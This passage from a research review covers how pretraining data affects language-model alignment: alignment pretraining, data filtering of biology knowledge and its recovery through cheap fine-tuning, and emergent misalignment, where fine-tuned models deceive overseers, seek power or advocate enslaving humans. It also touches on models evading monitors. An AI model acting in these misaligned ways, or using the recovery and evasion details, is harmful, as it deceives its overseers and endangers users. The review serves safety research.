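Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model the same way, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the results on the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

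| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misalignment text after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
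| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Alignment text after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Post-training narrowed the differences, but the model with alignment text throughout still chose the misaligned action far less often than the unfiltered one. Its rate rose from 9% to 13%, while the rates of the two models that received alignment text late rose much more, from 6% to 24% and from 1% to 15%. The researchers attribute such increases to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, and the test, which covers deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

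In the third row, the model that had read misalignment text throughout training began with a higher rate than the unfiltered model but ended with a lower one, 27% against 35%. The same reversal appeared on the textbook questions, where the final rates were 19% and 29%. If common behaviors were simply harder to train away, this model would have ended with the higher rate.

Tice and colleagues suggest, based on work on toxic pretraining data, that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Their results fit this, since post-training moved all three models with extra misalignment text further than the unfiltered model. It lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 1.0 in the model with misalignment text throughout and by 0.9 and 1.2 in the two that received it late, compared with 0.4 in the unfiltered model. The two late models still ended well above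 the unfiltered model, but they had also started much higher.

Some of this may be because post-training moves all the rates toward a middle value, since it also raised the lowest ones. That can't explain the reversal, because moving toward a common value would not carry one model past another. The reversal could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each version only once and their error bars cover changes in the wording of the prompt but not differences between pretraining runs. The misalignment rate of the model in question had also fallen sharply before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment text in its training data stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for this drop.

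The differences between models persisted after another 728 million tokens of unrelated fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model's rate stayed close to its level at the end of post-training. An earlier forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported that such training moved models' rates back toward their levels before post-training, so the result may depend on the setup.

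It is less clear whether the benefit would survive the post-training that developers use today. These models had no RL and little post-training by current standards. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on far more data and without these synthetic documents, scored 15% on the same questions, almost as low as the best model here. The earlier studies reviewed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) give mixed evidence. In one, the effects of training on synthetic documents about a model's principles persisted through RL, but in another, midtraining effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

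### No protection against emergent misalignment

A model that starts with a low rate of misaligned choices might also be harder to corrupt. To test this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on three narrow sets of harmful examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

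All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets. The rates varied, but no kind of pretraining data consistently led to lower rates than the others. After training on the financial advice, even the model pretrained with alignment text recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The fivefold difference in how often the base models chose misaligned actions therefore did not reliably predict how they would respond to narrow harmful training.

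These runs measured how misaligned the models became after a set amount of fine-tuning, not how much fine-tuning it took to make them misaligned. A large amount of fine-tuning can hide a difference in starting points. If a run added 5 to the log-odds of a misaligned choice, a model that started at 9% would end at 94%, and one that started at 45% would end at 99%. The alignment text might still have raised the number of harmful examples needed to reach a given rate of misaligned choices, such as 20%. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could check this without repeating the pretraining.

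A smaller experiment suggests that exposure matters more for hard tasks than for easy ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which every task had an aligned and a misaligned variant, and varied the share of the misaligned one in pretraining. For easy tasks, this share had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning. For hard tasks, a larger share led to more spread, with the change in other areas rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 times the change on the fine-tuned task. One plausible explanation is that a model can learn an easy bad behavior during fine-tuning, but needs earlier exposure to apply a difficult one widely.

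### What the two-choice test can show

The evidence for an effect on propensities comes largely from the two-choice questions, which measure something fairly narrow. A base model that picks an option is predicting what an AI in that situation would do. This is a reasonable way to estimate the starting probability of a behavior, but a model that picks "deceive the overseers" from a list might never do so in the middle of a task where the option isn't listed. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak to be tested on long tasks or tool use.

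GPT-5.2's answers are good evidence that the questions are clear. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The models with emergent misalignment also scored much higher on the test than they had before, which shows that the test responds to a kind of misalignment that also appears in free-form answers.

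Scores near 50% are harder to interpret because a model that guessed at random would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% in the model with misalignment text throughout could mean that it leaned further toward misaligned actions or became less decisive. The rates of 67% and 74% in the late versions are better evidence, since guessing can't produce them. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favor options by position. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so this tendency pulls the average toward 50% and may account for a little of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

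The matching documents are another concern, because a model that has read nearly 3,000 accounts of an AI choosing the good option in one scenario may simply recognize the scenario. The textbook questions address much of this concern, and the drop on them from 40% to 6% is probably the most informative result in the study. Testing a different kind of behavior, such as whether the model praises bad poems in ordinary conversation, would still give better evidence of whether the documents changed a general tendency.

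### Filtering out technical knowledge

Removing text from pretraining data has reduced models' knowledge more effectively than their propensities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked specialized biology knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless topics as a proxy for the dangerous material.

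The models were the same size and trained on the same amount of data as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, which reused the unfiltered model. Both filters flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used a classifier to restore many harmless documents, so it removed only about 5%.

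On a version of the test without easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model answered 44% correctly and the model with the weaker filter 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed general abilities, with the unfiltered model scoring 46% on MMLU and a filtered model 45%.

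The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards applied after pretraining. We would expect this if the filtered models had never learned the facts and the later safeguards had only suppressed their use.

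Filtering has clear limits as a safeguard. A filtered model could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Also, although 305 million tokens is a lot compared with earlier tests, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of that size costs under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be harder to obtain than the computing power.

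Maiwald and colleagues found that removing data had a similar strength and weakness in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more computation, but even the largest needed no more than about $80 worth.

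The interpretation of *Deep Ignorance* is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that slow recovery doesn't by itself prove that information is missing from a model, because the speed of recovery also depends on the form in which the model's weights are stored.

### Training against the removed text

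Documents filtered out of pretraining data can be left unused or used to train the model not to predict them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared these options, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents from an educational web corpus, amounting to 20% of its tokens. The second option, suppression, added an extra step after every fiftieth pretraining step. This extra step used the most medical of the removed documents and reversed the usual objective, making the medical text less probable.

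They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data did before fine-tuning.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
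| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression had little effect on how well the models predicted general text, but it somewhat reduced their performance on biology, the most closely related subject. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed to undo the suppression by less than half at every model size.

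The suppressed models processed more medical text than the filtered ones, yet medicine was harder to bring back in them, which a rule based on counting documents would not predict. The result depended on whether training pushed the model toward that text or away from it. The same problem would arise for a propensity such as flattery, because a count of flattering passages would not distinguish demonstrations to imitate from examples to avoid.

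Every method eventually failed, and even the 2.09 million tokens needed at the largest size came to only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. But how long filtering lasts depends on how recovery is tested, and the two studies tested it differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, and a question about one particular virus requires a particular fact. The models also differed in size, and Glarou and Jaggi's web corpus probably still contained a good deal of medicine after its most medical fifth was removed.

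### Why harmful compliance survives filtering

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered for harm in general instead of one technical subject, and got a very different result. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They gave every model the same safety training, then fine-tuned it briefly on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training by accident. Then they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

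The model pretrained on everything complied 38.8% of the time. The one pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time, so removing the harmful text slightly raised the compliance rate. Adding material lowered it. When the researchers rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the harm and added them to the safe ones, the rate fell to 33.6%. Dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell to about 8% when the researchers inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining and used a procedure that steered the model's output away from that marker.

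The pretraining data affected how easily the mathematics fine-tuning brought back compliance with harmful requests. Testing the models before that fine-tuning would not have revealed this effect, because they all complied with almost no harmful requests at that point.

Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small and keeping only the safest pages also made the corpus less varied, which could have weakened the model in other ways. The finding that filtering did not help is better supported.

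O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not on propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which need no precise information.

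The SFT calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the flattery in a corpus, lowering the starting probability from 1% to 0.1%. The amount of training needed to reach 50% rises only from 5.6 to 7.9, because the model still has to make just one adjustment, a little larger than before. Suppose instead that a filter removes 1,000 unrelated facts. Learning one doesn't help the model learn another, so fine-tuning has to supply all 1,000, and it can teach only those in its data.

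A propensity is also easy to rebuild from the data left after filtering. A model that has never read flattery has still read sincere praise, and can give the same praise to a bad poem. Compliance with harmful requests is even harder to filter out, because it draws on the general habit of doing what someone asks, and removing every example of that habit would make the assistant useless.

Adding text has improved AI behavior but has not clearly helped to suppress biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with false biology into midtraining to bury any true facts that the filter had missed. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and sometimes raised the model's biology score. For AI behavior, Tice and colleagues got far more from adding good examples than from removing bad ones, and removing AI text helped little once the good examples were present. A model can learn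 a preference from many loosely similar stories, but many unrelated errors don't add up to a coherent false belief. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false documents may also have been poorly made.

When Tice and colleagues removed AI text from the pretraining data, the rate at which the model chose misaligned actions fell from 45% to 31%. This drop in a propensity is compatible with the hypothesis, which is about how well a filter's effect holds up when someone tries to undo it. The filtered model's advantage shrank to 4 percentage points after ordinary post-training, and filtering gave no reliable protection against narrow harmful fine-tuning. Filtering can apparently lower the starting probability of a propensity without making it much harder to bring out.

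### How to test the explanation

The existing comparison combines several differences. The biology models were four times as large as the ones filtered for harm. The biology facts were rare and compliance was common, so rarity might explain the results just as well as the distinction between knowledge and propensity. The researchers also used different attacks. For biology, they fine-tuned on papers about the subject and then asked questions that those papers might not answer. For compliance, they fine-tuned on demonstrations of the behavior they were testing.

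A cleaner experiment would plant invented facts and an invented habit in the same corpus, in equal numbers of documents. The habit could be that characters always answer bad news with a riddle. Researchers would pretrain one model on the full corpus and another without the planted documents, then fine-tune both on half the facts and half the situations that call for the habit. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a few demonstrations should restore the habit in situations the fine-tuning never covered, while the other half of the facts should stay missing. If the habit is as hard to restore as the facts, rarity would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of planted documents would show how much frequency matters for each.

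Some dangerous behaviors, such as evading oversight, require both a willingness to deceive overseers and some knowledge of how they monitor the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions that filters could remove text about traps for misbehaving models and about monitoring models' written reasoning. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, this should make a model worse at avoiding detection but do little to reduce its willingness to try. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data to evade a monitor, then comparing how often they try and how often they succeed.

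## When fine-tuning brings out behaviors it did not target

Fine-tuning on one behavior can bring out others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has similar effects, whereas harmless training data usually has much less effect. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either insecure or secure code, then had another model score its answers to open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. The average score was 93 before fine-tuning, 94 after fine-tuning on secure code and 42 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

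Insecure code contains nothing about enslaving humans, so the model must have drawn on something it learned earlier. If it learned this in pretraining, how often similar material appeared in the pretraining data might affect how far misalignment spreads.

### The persona explanation

According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning on insecure code shifts a model toward the kinds of characters who would write it. These characters tend to be malicious or sarcastic, and they also give malicious answers about marriage and money.

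Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this argument. Let $V$ be a villain, $A$ an ordinary assistant and $x$ a training example. After the example, the odds of the villain are

$$\frac{P(V \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(x \mid V)}{P(x \mid A)}$$

Suppose the villain starts out 10,000 times less likely than the assistant, but is 100 times as likely to write insecure code. One example of insecure code cuts the odds against the villain to 100 to 1, and a second makes the two equally likely. If the villain had started out 100 times rarer, reaching equal odds would have taken three examples. Prevalence has only a logarithmic effect on the number of examples needed, as in the SFT calculation.

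How strongly the behavior points to a villain matters much more. If a villain is only twice as likely as the assistant to flatter, it takes about 13 examples of flattery to make the two characters equally probable. By then, a pleasant character who flatters everyone would probably fit the examples better than either.

Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and real training sets contain thousands of examples, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the explanation makes two testable predictions. The villain should already be present in the model before the harmful fine-tuning, and making it more active should be enough to cause misalignment.

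### Features that control misalignment

Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for both predictions in GPT-4o. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining data. Emergent misalignment increased when the researchers raised this "toxic persona" feature's activity and decreased when they lowered it.

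In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another copy on good advice about the same subject. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The copies trained on harmful advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the copies trained on good advice almost never did.

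Comparing the two copies showed which features the harmful content had changed. Most had no obvious connection to alignment. But in every model, the features that rose included some for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

The researchers chose 25 to 39 candidate features in each model and raised them one at a time in the copies trained on good advice. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Raising it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from those that had risen most almost never caused misalignment, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

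Conversely, lowering some of the harmful features in misaligned models, or raising some that fine-tuning had suppressed, brought the misalignment rate close to 1%. In Gemma 2 9B, raising a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment depends on features the model had before the harmful fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that those features came from pretraining. All four models had already gone through ordinary post-training. Safety training often includes jailbreak requests, so a feature for such requests may come as much from that training as from web text.

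### From villain stories to misaligned answers

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kinds of text that might have produced these features. The four models' training data was not public, so they used a million web documents from the Olmo 3 data as a substitute and found the ones on which each feature was most active. Several features, including the strongest one in Gemma 3, were most active on text about villains, such as descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites, dark roleplay, and stories of manipulation and domination. Others responded to an ironic or mocking tone on pages about many different subjects, so estimating the risk of misalignment by counting villain stories would miss text such as sarcastic opinion pieces.

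The search also provided a rough test of whether prevalence matters. Across 23 features that could cause misalignment, how often a feature was active had little relation to how much misalignment it caused (r = 0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The test can't show whether a feature needs a certain amount of text to form, because it included only features that had already formed.

If villain stories supplied the persona, fine-tuning on them might bring it out. To test this, the researchers selected the most relevant documents for three features and had a language model write a user prompt for each one. They removed clutter such as web formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. In a second version, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new prompt and response. They made a third version the same way from random web pages. The table shows the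 results with the highest misalignment rates for Gemma 3 27B, except for the last row, which shows the result at the same learning rate as the row above it.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Human-written villain documents with added prompts | 4.6% |
| New prompts and responses inspired by those documents | 10.4% |
| New prompts and responses inspired by random documents | 4.0% |

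The 4.6% in the first row is only a qualified success because 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The 10.4% came with fewer than 10% incoherent answers, but was still well below the 25% to 35% that harmful advice produced in the same model. The villainous content clearly contributed, since responses inspired by random pages caused less misalignment, but it worked only when a language model had turned it into a reply to a user.

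Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role rather than create a new one. This would explain why fine-tuning on the stories did not work. A story in which a villain threatens a hero shows how villains speak to heroes, which the model has already learned, while a villainous reply to a user's question is evidence about the assistant. The same distinction explains why the overall frequency of lying in pretraining data was a poor estimate of how often a base model would lie to a user.

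They also say that, as far as they know, no one had caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had already reported doing so in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange network, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

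Format is the most likely reason for the different results. A question from one person followed by a direct reply from another already looks like a chat with an assistant, while a fan page about a villain doesn't, even with a prompt added. But the studies also measured misalignment differently. Vetter and colleagues counted only answers that were both clearly misaligned and coherent. Zhang and colleagues mostly used average scores for harmlessness and alignment, which can fall when many answers get slightly worse. To isolate the effect of format, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the chemistry answers as people wrote them and the other on those answers rewritten as essays, and measure misalignment the same way in both.

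The persona explanation does not easily account for the upvoted answers, because a chemist whose answers readers like best is unlikely to be malicious. Zhang and colleagues discuss another possibility, that further fine-tuning partly overwrites a model's safety training and lets patterns from pretraining return. If this is right, a behavior's frequency in pretraining data should matter more, since the behaviors that return would presumably be the ones the base model was most likely to show.

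### Changing the share of misaligned examples

None of these studies varied how common misaligned behavior was in the pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* did, using small models trained on an artificial language. A larger misaligned share of the data increased the spread of misalignment for hard tasks but not for easy ones. Each example in the language is a sequence of abstract "steps", and each step can be written as several different strings of tokens, much as people can express one idea in different words. A domain determines which steps occur and how they follow one another, and a task determines which of those steps the model should give as its answer.

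Each task has two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily chose which one to call misaligned. In the easiest task, the aligned answer is the last step in the sequence and the misaligned answer is the first. In the hardest, the steps belong to two hidden groups, and the model must give all the steps from one group or all the steps from the other.

The researchers pretrained four models on data in which misaligned answers made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then fine-tuned each model on aligned answers in all 96 combinations of eight domains and twelve tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned each model for eight steps on misaligned answers in one combination and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95.

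| Task in the final fine-tuning | Misaligned share of pretraining data | Misaligned answers in other combinations | Relative to the fine-tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 32.5% to 100% | 15% to 18% | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Hardest | 32.5% | about 7% | about 0.20 |
| Hardest | 100% | about 15% | about 0.37 |

On the hardest task, tripling the share roughly doubled the spread. The misalignment rate on the fine-tuned combination itself (the third column divided by the fourth) rose only from roughly 35% to 41%. Prevalence therefore affected how far the behavior spread much more than how strongly fine-tuning brought it out on that combination.

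One explanation is that models need earlier exposure to a difficult behavior. A less interesting one is that a larger share in pretraining left more misaligned answers that the aligned fine-tuning never removed, and the measure counts these too. But the easiest task used the same four pretrained models and showed no such increase, which makes the second explanation less likely.

Even at the lowest share tested, misaligned answers made up about a third of the examples, so the results don't show what would happen at 1% or 0.01%. Real behaviors can differ in prevalence by factors of thousands. The artificial language also has no characters, and a "misaligned" answer in it is no worse than an aligned one. The experiment therefore can't test the persona explanation, although it does show that a narrowly trained change can spread without anything resembling a villainous persona.

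Another experiment in the same study suggests that familiarity with the task also matters. In a simpler world with six tasks, misalignment spread further across domains when the aligned model had been more accurate on the task. This could be because a model handles a well-learned task the same way in every domain, so a change in one domain affects them all. Six tasks are too few for much confidence in this result. If it holds more generally, a developer would need to know both how well a model has learned ordinary tasks such as giving advice and how much bad advice it has read.

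### Predicting where misalignment appears

Fine-tuned models are misaligned on some questions and not others, and similarity to the training data seems to explain much of the difference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* fine-tuned ordinary language models on harmful examples from three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, training on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to affect sports tutoring than summaries of medical text.

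Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured similarity from the model's internal activations. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a central point $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The distance of a test prompt with activations $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$d = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{a}, \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were to 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern doesn't just reflect some prompts getting harmful answers from any model.

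The figure of −0.73 makes the prediction look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues calculated it from the average scores of groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and they used the layer that gave the best result for each model. For the three datasets of harmful advice, but not for insecure code, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

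Distance was also a poor predictor of how small changes in wording affected harmfulness. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could shift its average harmfulness score across a range of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A direction fitted to the models' harmfulness scores on other prompts predicted these shifts better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

The pretrained model's answers test more directly whether starting probability matters. Zhang and colleagues asked pretrained and misaligned models the same questions and compared their harmlessness scores. The average correlation was about 0.3 in each of three question sets, so the pretrained model's score accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions in the misaligned models' scores. In the two larger sets, with 320 and 1,414 questions, the correlation was statistically significant for most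 of the misaligned models. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same comparison with an unrelated pretrained model, so even this weak relationship may only mean that some questions tend to get worse answers from any model.

A pretrained model's activations on a question predicted scores after fine-tuning better than its answer did. The activations accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores, and activations from the ordinary assistant model accounted for about as much. This suggests that much of what determines where misalignment will appear is already present before the harmful fine-tuning, but that little of it shows in the model's behavior.

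These results don't allow a fair ranking of distance and the pretrained model's scores as predictors. The −0.73 comes from averages over groups of prompts, while the 0.3 comes from individual questions, and the two studies used different test sets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that explanations of emergent misalignment are also hard to compare, because each rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods. It introduces a benchmark that measures eight misaligned behaviors before and after fine-tuning and compares every harmful dataset with a harmless one.

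The format of the training data affects how much misalignment appears, as well as where it appears. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. In one example, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returns the name of the model's favorite music. On average, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions, although a count of harmful ideas would be the same for both. The test questions were conversational, so this fits the finding that misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data.

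Superficial differences between datasets can mislead researchers too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice and found that a model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Matching the lengths removed most of this rapid recovery.

How closely a model fits the harmful data also strongly predicts how misaligned it becomes elsewhere. In repeated runs with different learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.84 between the two. They had hoped to find a schedule that taught the narrow behavior without the broad one, but none they tried made much difference.

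### Is there an evil persona?

Li and colleagues argue that their results contradict the idea of an evil persona, because an evil character would give evil answers to all kinds of questions. To test this, they made ordinary models behave badly without fine-tuning, by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples.

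The contrast is less clear in individual models. When the models were told to be evil, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma 3 but −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, about the same as in Olmo after fine-tuning. In at least one model, an evil persona can apparently look much like emergent misalignment on this test.

They also tested whether different harmful datasets change a model in the same way. After training on bad medical advice, a version of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its activations that they associated with this misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing the equivalent direction from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. The two datasets evidently did not activate the same misaligned persona.

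Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, reached a similar conclusion by asking models about themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fit it better. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although most of them were just as harmful. The model trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 92% of test questions.

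The models also differed in whether they recognized their own harmful answers. Given a choice between its own harmful answer and an alternative, the financial model picked its own 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless answers 97% of the time. Experiments on a larger Llama model showed a similar difference.

Defenders of the persona explanation can reasonably answer some of this. If the conversation so far affects which character a model writes, a question resembling the harmful training data could bring out a bad character more often than an unrelated question would. A dishonest lawyer would also probably claim to be honest. But if the explanation fits both a bad character who admits to being bad and one who denies it, it doesn't help much in predicting how fine-tuning on a new dataset will change a model's behavior.

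Critics of the explanation still have to account for the content of the misaligned answers. Distance from the training data can predict which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on bad medical advice should lead to talk of world domination. Vetter and colleagues' features offer an explanation, since raising a single one can produce such talk. Their strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misalignment, including megalomania and rigid views about gender. This also suggests that there are several bad characters rather than one.

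Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play any character. They had models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a model answered when playing the same person fell by 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code.

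Much of the damage therefore came from the fine-tuning itself, and insecure code added to it. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so the models had not simply become less capable. If harmful fine-tuning blurs the characters a model can play, the fine-tuned model may not closely match any villain in the pretraining data. The number of villains in that data would then be a poor predictor of the model's behavior.

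The persona explanation seems most convincing in a weaker form. In this version, harmful fine-tuning changes several existing features, some of them tied to kinds of character, and most affects responses to prompts like those in training. A behavior's frequency in pretraining data may influence which features form, but there is little evidence that it determines how strongly fine-tuning activates them.

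### Behaviors that appear together

When fine-tuning on one behavior brings out another, the reason may be that the pretraining text links the two. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by creating new links. They invented characters, each with two unrelated traits, such as Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. A language model wrote 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The researchers then trained existing models on these documents, mixed with about the same amount of ordinary web text.

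They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait, such as the rubber-duck style. The effect depended on whether a model had been trained on the documents.

| Training | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | At or near 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the first trait only | Rises | 0% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on the first trait | Rises | 23% to 93% |

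The range covers three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. One character was an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After reading about this alien, a model fine-tuned only to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to describe subjugating humanity as its goal. When the model was fine-tuned to express an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead, this goal appeared in at most 10% of answers, so the effect depended on which trait was trained.

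An untargeted behavior can be very rare at first and still emerge this strongly because its probability is a weighted average over the characters the model might be writing. The overall rate of lying was likewise an average over kinds of text.

Suppose a character like Ducky has a probability of 0.01% and discourages friendships 90% of the time, while no other character ever does. Before fine-tuning, the probability of discouraging friendships is 0.009%, so a test of 100 answers would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it. If fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style raises the character's probability to 50%, the probability of discouraging friendships rises to 45%.

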